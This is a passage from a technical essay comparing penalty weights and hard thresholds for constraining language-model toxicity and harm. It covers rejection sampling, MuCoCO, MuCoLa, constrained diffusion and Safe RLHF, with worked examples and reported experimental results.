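The heating experiment behaved as this theory predicts. Chen and colleagues penalized only temperatures outside the comfortable range. At a weight of 100,000, the penalty gave the same results as the strict limit. At 3,000, discomfort on the training scenarios rose sixfold, and at 1,000 the controller more or less stopped maintaining comfort. The non-convexity argument therefore counts against penalizing every unit of toxicity down to zero. It is much weaker against a fixed penalty on the excess, but such a penalty already contains a threshold.

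### Mixing texts at random

The most serious objection to the second argument is that a language model can vary its answers. Suppose it writes X 18% of the time and Z 82% of the time. Its average toxicity score is 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.09, the same as Y's. Its average loss is 0.18 × 1.0 + 0.82 × 3.0 = 2.64, which is lower than Y's 2.8. On average, the mixture is better than Y, so by this measure a method that never selects Y loses nothing.

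The dual gives 2.6 because a mixture of 20% X and 80% Z has an average score of 0.1, the limit, and an average loss of 2.6. No other mixture within that limit has a lower average loss. The dual's answer is therefore correct for a threshold on the average score, but not for a developer who wants every text to pass.

This holds far beyond three texts. In research on decisions with several goals, a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions, and it may choose at random. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes how to build such policies by picking one of several fixed policies at random, and reports that no other policy beats these mixtures on every goal. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), the averages that random policies can achieve form a convex set, so weighted sums are enough to find every policy on the Pareto front. *Computing the Exact Pareto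 Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the best policy never has to mix more fixed policies than there are goals. With loss and toxicity as the only goals, two are enough, such as always writing X and always writing Z.

A penalty weight can therefore do the same job as an average threshold, but with complications. In the example, the right weight is exactly 4, where X and Z tie, and the weight doesn't determine how often to write each. A slightly lower weight gives only X, and a slightly higher one gives only Z. Methods that also reward staying close to the original model avoid this jump because they spread probability over many texts and shift it gradually as the weight changes.

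The other complication is that the theorems allow every possible policy, while a neural network of a given design can represent only some of them. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) finds that weighted sums cannot reach every point on the front for ordinary networks that perform several tasks. It proposes training two networks and choosing between them at random for each input, which makes the front convex again. A language model already samples at random, but its training may not find the right mixture.

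None of this helps with a per-output threshold, because the mixture's 2.64 is an average over many users, 18% of whom receive a text that scores 0.50. MuCoCO searches for one text at a time, often a translation or paraphrase for one reader, so a limit on each output is the natural requirement. The argument from non-convexity therefore supports thresholds on single texts but gives little support to thresholds on averages.

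### Leaving acceptable text alone

The remaining argument applies when a method samples varied texts, as MuCoLa does, instead of searching for the best one. Its premise is that the language model's own distribution is worth keeping, except for the texts that are too toxic. A threshold keeps the proportions among the texts that pass, as in the earlier example with A, B and C, while a penalty changes them. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a weighted sum changes the goal from sampling from the language model to sampling from some other distribution.

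Four texts show the size of the effect.

| Text | Toxicity score | Probability under the model | Minimizing the score | Threshold of 0.1 | Penalty weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| K | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.449 |
| L | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.303 |
| M | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.165 |

Minimizing the score always produces M, which the model would otherwise write once in 20 attempts. The threshold removes J and doubles the other probabilities, because half of the model's output passes. The penalty cuts the ratio of K's probability to M's from 6 to 2.7, although both texts pass the threshold. It also still produces J, which fails the threshold, in about 8% of draws.

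There is a precise sense in which the threshold changes the model as little as possible. The usual measure of how far a distribution C is from the model's distribution P is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(C‖P) = Σ_y C(y) · log( C(y) / P(y) )

It is zero if the two are identical and grows as C favors texts that P makes rare. Let q be the share of the model's output that passes the threshold, and write P* for the distribution that the threshold produces. Statisticians would describe P* as P conditioned on passing:

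P*(y) = P(y)/q if p_toxic(y) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

Now take any distribution C that meets the per-output threshold. It can give probability only to texts that pass, and for those texts P(y) = q · P*(y). Substituting this into the formula gives

KL(C‖P) = KL(C‖P*) + log(1/q)

The last term is the same for every such C. The term before it is never negative, and it is zero only if C equals P*. So P* is closer to the original model than any other distribution that meets the threshold on every output.

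Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, derive this from a more general theorem and use it to define what a controlled language model should be. In the example, q is 0.5, so the distance from P* to the model is log 2, or about 0.69. Always writing M also meets the threshold, but its distance from the model is log 20, or about 3.00. The difference, 2.30, is that policy's distance from P*. If only one text in 100 passes, even P* is 4.6 away from the model.

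The theorem that Khalifa and colleagues use also covers thresholds on the average score, and for those the penalty changes the model least. If the average score must equal a given number, the distribution closest to the model has the form P(y) · e^(−λ · p_toxic(y)), which is exactly what a penalty weight produces. In the example, the per-output threshold leaves an average score of 0.063. A penalty weight of about 13 gives the same average at a distance of 0.59 from the model, compared with 0.69 for the threshold, because J still appears in about 4% of draws. Each method makes the smallest change for its own kind of requirement, so the third argument, like the second, applies only to per-output thresholds.

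A penalty could avoid the distortion by applying only to the amount above the limit. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) analyzes an extreme version, in which a text gets a fixed reward for passing a check and none for failing. The reward multiplies the probability of every passing text by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same whatever the weight on the reward. As that weight grows, the probability of failing texts shrinks toward zero and the distribution approaches P*.

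Training may not reach that distribution. Kruszewski and colleagues study models that learn to write mathematical proofs, which a program checks. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on a few kinds of correct answer, even though the ideal distribution would include them all. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) also describes training that mostly reinforces correct answers that were already probable. A pass/fail rule therefore protects variety in principle, but a training method can still lose it. Both works concern correct reasoning, so their findings may not hold for toxicity.

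Khalifa and colleagues argue for staying close to the original model because researchers who pushed hard on a reward often got incoherent text. Open-ended writing has no correct answer to compare with, so the original model serves as the standard of fluency. But P* preserves the model's faults along with its fluency. If the acceptable texts mention men four times as often as women, the threshold keeps that ratio, and correcting it takes a separate requirement on the whole distribution. Khalifa and colleagues designed their method partly to make such corrections.

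### Scores of 0.001, 0.099 and 0.101

The third argument also assumes that every text below the threshold is equally acceptable. With a limit of 0.1, a text that scores 0.099 counts the same as one that scores 0.001, while one that scores 0.101 fails. If the scores are calibrated, the text at 0.099 is 99 times as likely to be toxic as the one at 0.001, and almost as likely as the one at 0.101. Someone who wants fewer toxic texts has good reason to prefer 0.001 to 0.099, and a penalty reflects that preference.

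One reply is that the classifier may not be able to tell such texts apart. With ten raters, the share who mark a comment as toxic can only change in steps of one tenth, so a single comment's label can't distinguish 0.001 from 0.099. But a classifier learns from many similar comments and can pick up finer differences than any one label contains. The objection stands if texts that score near 0.1 turn out to be toxic more often than those near zero, which a developer can check.

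Another reply defends indifference to harmlessness gains beyond the threshold. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) draws on Herbert Simon's work on human decisions, in which people often pursue one main goal and ask only that the others be good enough. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a threshold. When GPT-4 judged helpfulness, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate was 22.3 percentage points higher than that of a method that balances several goals. This is roughly the expected result, since SITAlign stops optimizing harmlessness once it reaches the threshold. It shows that forgoing further harmlessness can increase helpfulness, but not whether the extra harmlessness would have been worth more.

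A developer who cares about differences below the limit can add a second threshold, for example by requiring that every text score at most 0.1 and that the average score be at most 0.05. In the four-text example, the distribution under the per-output threshold averages 0.063, so it would meet the first requirement but fail the second.

The other option is a small penalty below the limit:

P(y) · e^(−λ · p_toxic(y)) if p_toxic(y) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

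With a weight of 5, the probabilities of K, L and M change from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.547, 0.318 and 0.135. By the theorem that Khalifa and colleagues use, a limit on the average combined with a limit on each text leads to a distribution of the same form, and the average determines the weight. The penalty brings back the difficulty of choosing λ, but a poor choice now does less damage because it cannot let J back in, though it can distort the proportions among texts that pass.

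The sharp cutoff at 0.101 is harder to remove. A filter has to accept or reject each text, so some nearly identical scores will always have different outcomes. This matters little if the model has many other good continuations, but it can matter a great deal if the model has none. Suppose the only useful answer scores 0.101, just over the limit, and every text below the limit is close to gibberish. The developer is left with near-gibberish, because a constraint doesn't limit how much usefulness a developer gives up to satisfy it.

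### Requirements and preferences

Economists and engineers call the amount by which an objective worsens when a limit is tightened by one unit the limit's "shadow price". In the example, moving from X to Y adds 1.8 to the loss and removes 0.4 of excess toxicity, so the shadow price is 4.5 per unit. A developer who thinks a unit of excess toxicity does less harm than 4.5 units of loss should prefer X, and for that developer a threshold of 0.1 would be a mistake.

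Chen and colleagues tested this reasoning by changing how much comfort counted in the final score of their buildings. The official rules valued comfort at about four times its shadow price (the cost of providing slightly more of it), and the strict limit did as well as the best penalty. When comfort was valued below its shadow price, the penalty did better, by 1.8% at a tenth of the official value and by 28% at a hundredth. The results were less clear for controllers that learned by trial and error. Those trained with a fixed penalty never learned to keep rooms comfortable, even though the penalty's weight was well above the shadow price, while those trained with a self-adjusting weight achieved the lowest overall loss. The longest training was run only twice per method.

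Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences, and that a hard limit can draw a sharper line than the problem warrants. But for non-negotiable requirements, they object to a penalty even when it happens to work, because it lets good enough performance outweigh the requirement and gives nobody a stated level to check the result against. A developer who writes "at most 0.1" commits to a level that others can test, while "weight 10" specifies no such level.

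They also answer two practical complaints about constrained training. The first is that it can be unstable, and they reply that a penalty only moves the difficulty into choosing the weight. The second is that a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data, and they reply that penalties are no better. This second complaint fully applies to a limit that a developer imposes only in training. A threshold checked on each output during generation is affected differently, because the program scores the text it is about to release.

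Some prompts have no answer that meets every requirement. A user may ask for a quotation from a racist speech, and every faithful answer may score above the toxicity limit of 0.1. A penalty still ranks the candidates and returns the best compromise, but a strict threshold leaves nothing to return, so a developer needs a rule for such cases. Chen and colleagues minimise the violation first and then reduce costs. MuCoCO, from Kumar and colleagues, returns the candidate that satisfies the most constraints. If toxicity is the only constraint, that rule can release a text above the limit, so a developer who treats the limit as absolute would have to return a refusal instead.

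## Generating text under a threshold

The simplest way to enforce a per-output threshold is to draw texts from the model until one scores at or below ε. This procedure, called rejection sampling, needs only finished texts and their scores, so it works even when the model and the classifier run on somebody else's servers.

### Drawing until a text passes

Rejection sampling produces exactly the distribution P* from the previous section, which is closer to the original model than any other distribution that meets the threshold. Let q again be the share of the model's output that passes. The program returns a passing text y on its first draw with probability P(y), on its second with probability (1 − q) · P(y), because the first draw has to fail, and so on. Adding these up gives

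P(y) · [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = P(y)/q

which is P*(y).

The number of draws averages 1/q. In the example with texts J, K, L and M, half of the output passes, so the program needs two draws on average. If one text in 100 passes, it needs 100 on average, and in 37% of cases the first 100 draws all fail. An overall pass rate can hide prompts with low pass rates. Suppose half of all prompts have a pass rate of 90% and the other half have a pass rate of 1%. The overall rate is 45.5%. If every prompt had that rate, the program would need about 2.2 draws per prompt, but the true average is about 51, and nearly all the draws are for prompts with the 1% pass rate.

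Any real system has to stop drawing new texts at some point, even if none has passed. If it then refuses to answer, every text it releases has met the threshold, but if it releases the last draw anyway, the threshold only makes failing texts less likely.

Best-of-n sampling, a close relative of rejection sampling, draws a fixed number of texts and always returns the one with the lowest score. It therefore minimizes the score instead of limiting it. With 100 draws from the same four texts, it would return M, the cleanest and rarest, 99% of the time, whereas rejection sampling returns M 10% of the time. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) points out that best-of-n ignores the constraint until a text is finished, so the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially when few texts pass. Rejection sampling has the same weakness.

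MuCoCO and MuCoLa instead start with a poor text and improve it using the gradients of the language model and the classifier. A gradient is a list of slopes, each measuring how much a score would change if one of the numbers representing the text changed slightly.

### MuCoCO: a search for one text

Gradient-based optimization makes small changes, which isn't possible with whole words, so Kumar and colleagues' MuCoCO replaces each token with a soft token, a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Every token is equally probable at every position at the start. The program then adjusts these probabilities for 100 steps without changing the language model or the classifiers.

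The adjustments follow a Lagrangian, which combines the main objective with the constraint. Write f(y) for the quantity that the constraint limits and b for its limit. The Lagrangian is

−log P(y|x) + λ · (f(y) − b)

and each further constraint adds a term with its own multiplier. At every step the program does three things:

1. It picks the most probable token at each position and feeds the resulting sentence to the language model and the classifiers.
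2. It computes the gradient of the Lagrangian and lowers the probability of tokens that would increase it. Each probability is multiplied by e^(−50 · gradient), and the program rescales the list so that it adds up to one.
3. It changes the multiplier to max(0, λ + 2 · (f(y) − b)).

The method adjusts the text to lower the Lagrangian and the multiplier to raise it, so the multiplier grows while the text violates the limit and shrinks once the text satisfies it.

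Because λ takes time to shrink, a large λ keeps pushing the text away from the limit long after the text has passed. Eventually λ reaches zero, the constraint stops affecting the updates, the text drifts back over the limit and the cycle repeats. Damping reduces these swings by using λ + (f(y) − b) instead of λ as the weight when the program updates the text. If λ is 2 and the text exceeds the limit by 1.5, the weight is 3.5. If the text is 0.5 under the limit, the weight drops to 1.5 even though λ is still 2.

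In early experiments, Kumar and colleagues also found that the program quickly produced sentences that satisfied the classifiers but were not fluent, much like the adversarial examples that researchers construct to fool classifiers. To address this, they used threshold annealing. The limits start so loose that any sentence meets them and stay there for 40 steps while the language model shapes a fluent sentence. They then tighten steadily until step 80 and stay fixed for the last 20 steps.

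In the formality experiments, the limit on −log p_formal started at 10, which allowed any sentence with a formality probability above 0.005%, and ended at −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The limit fell linearly, so the minimum probability rose mostly near the end. It was only 0.5% halfway through the decline, at step 60, but reached 20% at step 76 and 50% at step 80.

MuCoCO also needs the output length to be set in advance. It first generates an ordinary output of length L, then runs the whole search for each length from L − 5 to L + 5. Among the results that meet every constraint, it returns the one to which the language model assigns the highest probability. If no result meets every constraint, it still returns a text.

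In one test of MuCoCO, Kumar and colleagues used a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to rewrite 1,312 informal English sentences in a formal style. A separate classifier judged 78% of the unconstrained rewrites to be formal. FUDGE, a method that adjusts next-token probabilities with a classifier trained on unfinished text, reached 85%, and MuCoCO reached 93%. With only the formality constraint, MuCoCO's rewrites strayed further from the original meaning than the unconstrained ones. With two added constraints requiring similarity to the source, 92% were formal and their meaning was slightly closer to the original than that of the unconstrained rewrites.

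Translation was harder. The test set contained 1,360 French subtitle lines that a standard system had translated informally. MuCoCO made 30% of the translations formal, or 23% when it also had to stay close in meaning to the French, compared with 6% for FUDGE. MuCoCO's target was a formality probability of at least 0.5 for every sentence, so either its search often fell short of that threshold or the classifier used to guide the search scored sentences differently from the one used to grade the results. Two human annotators compared 100 of these translations with the standard ones and agreed on 79. Of those 79, they preferred MuCoCO's version in 37% and the standard one in 18%.

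### MuCoLa: adding noise to get varied texts

MuCoCO returns a single text for each input, and running it from different starting points adds little variety. In MuCoLa, Kumar and colleagues made two changes to turn MuCoCO's search into a sampler.

Kumar and colleagues first replaced the soft tokens with embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a language model stores for each token, and it is much shorter than a list of probabilities over the vocabulary. This saves memory, so a 24-gigabyte graphics card could handle texts of 500 tokens instead of 20 with one classifier as a constraint. However, the classifier must use the same embeddings as the language model, so they trained their own toxicity classifier around GPT-2's embedding table. An outside service such as Perspective cannot supply the gradients that the method needs.

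The other change was random noise. MuCoLa uses the Lagrangian as an energy function, a number that is lower for text that is likely under the model and meets the constraints. At each step it updates the embeddings e as follows:

e ← nearest token embeddings to [ e − η · ∇E(e) + √(2ηβ) · z ]

Here E is the energy, ∇E is its gradient, η is the step size, z is random noise drawn from a bell curve and β sets the noise's strength. Without the rounding to the nearest embeddings, this is Langevin dynamics, a technique from physics. On a smooth energy landscape, with small steps and β fixed at 1, a long run visits each point roughly in proportion to e^(−E), so it spends most of its time at low energies without settling at the lowest. MuCoLa starts β at 5 and lowers it to 0.05 over 100 steps, so that the search explores widely before it settles, then continues for up to 150 more steps.

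After each update, the program rounds every list of numbers to the closest one that belongs to a real token, a step called projection. Kumar and colleagues found that without projection most of the low-energy results were garbled, because points between real tokens can have low energies without corresponding to sensible text.

The multiplier λ starts at zero, and the program updates it only every 20 steps, with a step size of 1. More frequent updates would make λ fluctuate during the early steps, when noise dominates and the text is still nonsense. If the text stops changing but still breaks the limit, the program updates λ at every step until the text changes again.

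A text that meets the limit and stops changing may have stopped only because the steps were too small. The program therefore increases the step size over the next 40 steps and returns the text if it still does not change. If a run reaches 250 steps, the program looks for texts that recurred at least five times and returns the one most probable under the language model. If there are none, it starts over. If the restarts also fail, it returns an ordinary sample from the language model, drawn with nucleus sampling.

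Kumar and colleagues defend this fallback as a way to avoid releasing half-finished text and state that it applies whether or not the sample meets the constraint, so MuCoLa does not guarantee that its output meets the threshold. A developer who needs a guarantee could score the fallback sample too and redraw or refuse if it fails, but this would bring back rejection sampling for the hardest prompts.

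### What the multiplier does after the text passes

Kumar and colleagues argue that MuCoLa avoids the distortion that a penalty causes. They write that once the text meets the constraint, λ gradually falls to zero, so the energy becomes −log P(y) and the output is a sample from the language model itself. A short calculation shows how far this is true.

They state classifier constraints in terms of the label they want, on a logarithmic scale. A toxicity threshold of 0.01 then means that the probability of the non-toxic label must be at least 0.99, or

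−log(1 − p_toxic(y)) ≤ −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01005

Suppose that the toxicity score is 0.6 at the first update of λ, 0.3 at the second and 0.005 at the third.

| Toxicity score at the update | −log(1 − score) | Amount over the limit | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.357 | 0.347 | 1.25 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | −0.005 | 1.25 |

The multiplier λ rises quickly but falls very slowly, because each update lowers it only by the amount a text is under the threshold, which is never more than 0.01005. Even if every later text scored zero, λ would need 125 more updates to reach zero. At one update every 20 steps, that is 2,500 steps, ten times the length of a full run. Damping makes almost no difference, since it lowers the weight by only 0.005.

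Kumar and colleagues' conclusion is still nearly right for texts that pass. With λ at 1.25, the energy gives each text a weight of P(y) · (1 − p_toxic(y))^1.25. This raises the weight of a text that scores 0.001 by only 1% relative to one that scores 0.009, so the proportions among passing texts barely change. The classifier also affects the text less as p_toxic falls, because the slope of −log(1 − p_toxic) with respect to the classifier's raw output z is p_toxic. After the third update, λ times this slope is 1.25 × 0.005, about a sixtieth of its value after the second.

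The same formula shows that the energy makes failing texts less likely but does not rule them out. A text that scores 0.6 keeps 32% of its weight. If λ reached zero, the energy would not penalize toxic text, and the program would sample from the unrestricted model instead of from P*. In practice, enforcing the threshold depends on λ rising again when the text drifts over the limit and on the program checking the text before stopping early.

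The result also depends on how the developer writes the limit. The requirement log p_toxic ≤ log 0.01 admits the same texts, but λ would then go to 4.1, 7.5 and 6.8 after the three scores. At 6.8, ignoring damping, a text that scores 0.001 becomes about three million times more likely relative to one that scores 0.009, so the energy would stay far from the plain model's until λ fell much further.

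### Does the sampler reach its target?

Even a correct energy does not ensure a correct sample. MuCoLa belongs to a family of methods called Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, in which a program changes a text again and again at random so that, in the long run, it visits each text with the intended frequency. The usual way to guarantee those frequencies is an accept-or-reject rule called Metropolis–Hastings. If the program is at text y and proposes y′, it moves with probability

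min(1, [π(y′) · g(y|y′)] / [π(y) · g(y′|y)])

and otherwise stays put. Here π is the intended distribution and g(y′|y) is the chance of proposing y′ from y. MuCoLa has no such step and accepts every change.

*Structured Voronoi Sampling* (Amini, Du and Cotterell, 2023) argues that projection makes matters worse, because Langevin dynamics relies on reversible moves and rounding to the nearest token makes them irreversible. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) adds that MuCoLa computes gradients only at real tokens, and that those gradients do not determine how the energies of different texts compare. Adding Metropolis–Hastings to MuCoLa would be impractical, because the probability of each proposal involves a high-dimensional integral.

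Du and colleagues measured the error in a toy language with two words, small enough to calculate exactly which distribution each method converges to. MuCoLa came fairly close to the intended distribution for some step sizes but did not match it for any. They then ran MuCoLa on GPT-2 without any constraint and compared its energies with the average over 2,000 ordinary samples. MuCoLa's energy fell at first and then stayed biased, while two samplers of their own, which include the accept-or-reject step, settled at the right level. In a similar test, Amini and colleagues found that MuCoLa returned the model's most probable texts too often. The rule that picks the most probable recurring text at the end of a run would skew its output further toward those texts.

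Correct sampling also helped in practice. Both groups trained GPT-2 on restaurant descriptions and asked for a given type of food. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, a separate classifier found the right food in 58% of MuCoLa's texts, and the texts had a perplexity of 33.1. The best of the new samplers reached 99% and a perplexity of 5.2, close to the unconstrained model's 5.1. The test used only 140 sentences per method.

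These experiments tested MuCoLa's noise and projection but not its threshold, because both groups gave the classifier a fixed weight instead of a multiplier that changes during sampling. When the multiplier changes, so does the energy, and the guarantees for an MCMC method with one fixed target no longer apply directly. The experiments are good evidence that MuCoLa's texts do not follow P* exactly, but they do not show how much the changing multiplier adds to the error.

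### The toxicity experiment

Kumar and colleagues tested MuCoLa on GPT-2 Large with a threshold of 0.01. They used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and drew the usual 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each.

They compared it with DAPT, GeDi, DExperts and FUDGE. DAPT trains the language model further on non-toxic text. GeDi adjusts each next-token probability with a smaller language model trained to generate both toxic and non-toxic text. DExperts does so with two models, one trained on non-toxic text and one on toxic text.

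| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Judged grammatical | Dist-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no constraint | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 88.3% | 0.58 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 91.2% | 0.57 |
| FUDGE | 0.437 | 0.371 | 12.97 | 88.5% | 0.47 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 85.5% | 0.62 |
| DExperts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 89.8% | 0.56 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 0.088 | 29.92 | 88.2% | 0.55 |

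With no constraint, GPT-2 produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic for 52% of prompts. MuCoLa cut this to 8.8%, the lowest figure in the table, while DExperts had a slightly lower expected maximum toxicity. The share of individual continuations that were toxic is much smaller. It would be about 2.9% for GPT-2, 0.5% for DExperts and 0.4% for MuCoLa if every prompt carried the same risk, and higher if toxic continuations clustered on certain prompts.

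Kumar and colleagues also claim that MuCoLa's perplexity is the closest to that of unconstrained text, which would support the idea that a threshold leaves acceptable text alone. Their paper gives two perplexities for unconstrained GPT-2, 25.45 in the table and 38.6 in the caption. MuCoLa is the closest to the table's figure, 4.5 away, with DAPT next at 5.8. If the caption's figure were correct, DExperts would be closest at 0.4, followed by DAPT at 7.4 and MuCoLa at 8.7. But 38.6 is also GPT-2's perplexity in their sentiment experiment, which used other prompts, so it looks like a copying error. If so, MuCoLa is the closest, though only narrowly ahead of DAPT.

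Human annotators compared MuCoLa with DExperts on 200 of the prompts, and most comparisons ended in a tie. On toxicity, 8.5% of the judgments favored MuCoLa and 9.5% favored DExperts. On fluency, the figures were 22.5% and 23%. MuCoLa did better at staying on topic, by 22.5% to 19%, but that gap could be due to chance.

It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from the threshold, because the methods differ in many other ways. The comparison doesn't include MuCoLa with a fixed penalty weight, which would have isolated the threshold's effect, or rejection sampling with the same classifier and limit of 0.01. Rejection sampling would have exactly preserved GPT-2's relative probabilities among the texts that pass. It might also have taken little extra compute if only a few percent of GPT-2's continuations are toxic, though that depends on how many harmless texts the classifier scores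 above 0.01.

The result is also mostly of historical interest. GPT-2 Large dates from 2019 and has fewer than a billion parameters, and the continuations were only 20 tokens long. In a related experiment on positive sentiment, Kumar and colleagues found that 50-token texts often ended in repetition. They explain that MuCoLa searches for probable text, and language models assign unusually high probability to repeated phrases.

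### Later samplers

More recent methods address some of these weaknesses. SConE, the method in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, returns to generating text from left to right but evaluates possible continuations before choosing each token. For each likely next token, a helper model, ModernBERT, generates a complete continuation, which a classifier scores. The program then uses the classifier's gradient to estimate the average score of many similar continuations without generating them, and multiplies the token's probability by that estimate. Ahmed and colleagues report in their preprint that more than 95% of the outputs satisfied the constraint in tests on toxicity, sentiment and topic, with no loss of quality. The abstract of the NeurIPS version describes the probability of satisfying the constraint only as high.

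SConE targets the model's distribution conditioned on the text being non-toxic, rather than applying a threshold. It treats the classifier's score as the probability that a text is toxic, so each text y has a weight of P(y) · (1 − p_toxic(y)). In the earlier example, text J scores 0.30 and would fail a limit of 0.1, but under this rule it would still make up 43% of the output. If nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, the two approaches give almost the same distribution. They differ most for texts with intermediate scores, which a threshold either admits in full or removes.

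*Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Cardei, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) builds a threshold into another kind of language model, the diffusion model. It starts with a sequence of blanks or random tokens and fills in or corrects all positions over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. A rough version of the whole text therefore exists from early on, which suits a property like toxicity that depends on the whole text.

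After each of these steps, the program looks for token probabilities that are as close as possible to the model's own, measured by KL divergence, and whose most probable text has a score g below a limit τ. It does so by minimizing

KL divergence + λ · excess + (μ/2) · excess²

where the excess is max(0, g − τ). While the text fails, λ grows in proportion to the excess, and μ grows by a constant factor up to a maximum. This corrects the flaw in MuCoLa's multiplier. When a text passes, the excess is zero and both penalty terms vanish, however large λ and μ have become, so the multiplier no longer needs to fall for the constraint to stop interfering.

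Cardei and colleagues describe the toxicity threshold as tunable and report that no output exceeded it. They criticize earlier gradient-based samplers because those cannot enforce a hard limit. However, their own procedure is guaranteed to find a passing text only when the allowed set is convex. The set of texts that pass a neural classifier is not convex, so the absence of violations is an experimental result. Rejection sampling that ends in a refusal if no draw passes also has no violations, by construction. A projection method is therefore worth using only if it finds good texts when few draws would pass, and does so with a reasonable amount of computation. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) puts that amount at 5 to 20 times the usual. Staying close to the model at each step also does not ensure that the finished texts follow P*.

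Other work keeps the accept-or-reject rule but does not use gradients. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) applies Metropolis–Hastings to text that must follow a formal grammar, such as computer code. Over many steps, the samples approach the model's own distribution restricted to valid texts. Every proposed text is valid because a grammar checker can rule out bad tokens as the model writes, but no such checker exists for toxicity.

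The rule itself still applies, though. A program can start from a text that passes, cut it at a random point and let the model rewrite the rest to the same length. The probabilities in the Metropolis–Hastings formula then cancel, so the program accepts the new text if it passes and keeps the old one if it fails. Every text in the chain meets the threshold, and in the long run their frequencies approach P* for texts of that length. The method can reuse a good beginning, which plain rejection sampling throws away, but successive texts resemble one another. When almost nothing passes, the program still needs a passing text to start from, and it may then stay on that text for a very long time.

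## Training and steering models under a cost threshold

Rejection sampling and MuCoLa spend extra computation on every answer. Training spends it in advance: a developer adjusts the model's weights until its ordinary samples meet a limit, and afterward the model answers at its normal speed. The limit then applies to the model's behavior over many prompts instead of to one text:

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

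Here x is a prompt from a collection the developer chooses, and y is the model's response. The reward R is higher for more helpful responses, the cost C is higher for more harmful ones, and d is the threshold. Because the limit applies to an average, it allows the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues object to.

### Safe RLHF

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that get a high reward. Each comparison has to cover both helpfulness and harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers the question fully, which is more helpful, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks, which is safer. An annotator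 who can choose only one has to decide how much each quality counts.

Dai and colleagues therefore asked for separate judgments. Crowdworkers first labeled each response as safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69.00% of the helpfulness judgments and 66.53% of the safety judgments, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

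The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. It gives each response a number, and the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

σ(R₁ − R₂)

where σ is the same sigmoid function that a toxicity classifier uses. Only the difference between two rewards affects this probability, so adding 5 to every reward would change nothing. Costs need a fixed zero, because otherwise a threshold on them would have no meaning. Dai and colleagues supply one by training the cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. From the rankings it learns which of two responses is more harmful, and from the labels it learns to make σ(C) high for unsafe responses and low for safe ones. This amounts to comparing each response with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero.

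Training then repeats three steps:

1. The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far one update can move the model, makes responses with a high value of (R − λC)/(1 + λ) more likely. A further penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.
3. The program raises the multiplier λ if the average cost is above the threshold and lowers it if the average is below.

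The simplest form of the third step is MuCoCO's rule, applied to an average:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (average cost − d))

Suppose λ is 1.0, the step size is 0.5, the average cost is 0.3 and d is 0. The new multiplier is 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.15. In the next round, a response needs 1.15 units of extra reward to make up for one extra unit of cost, up from 1.0. Dividing by 1 + λ in the second step keeps the updates from growing with λ. In the example, the weight on the reward falls from 0.50 to 0.47 and the weight on the cost rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

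Dai and colleagues use a slightly different rule, which changes the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + step size × λ × (average cost − d)

In the example, this rule gives 1.16 instead of 1.15. It keeps λ above zero, but it also makes λ rise slowly when it is small. If λ has fallen to 0.1, the same violation raises it only to 0.1015, whereas the simple rule would raise it to 0.25. A model that drifts over the limit after a long safe period therefore gets a weak correction at first.

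### Costs and probabilities

A cost threshold of 0 can't be compared directly with a toxicity threshold of 0.1, because the two numbers are on different scales. If the cost model is calibrated, a cost of 0 means an even chance that people would label the response unsafe, and a probability of 0.1 corresponds to a cost of about −2.2. Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the second and third. A single response with a cost of −3 would have a probability of about 0.047 of being labeled unsafe.

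However, an average cost of −3 does not imply an average probability of 0.047, as the earlier example with costs of −10 and 5 showed. The two scales also measure different things. Polite instructions for bribing an official might have a low toxicity score but a high cost, because financial crime is one of the 14 categories.

### Results of Safe RLHF

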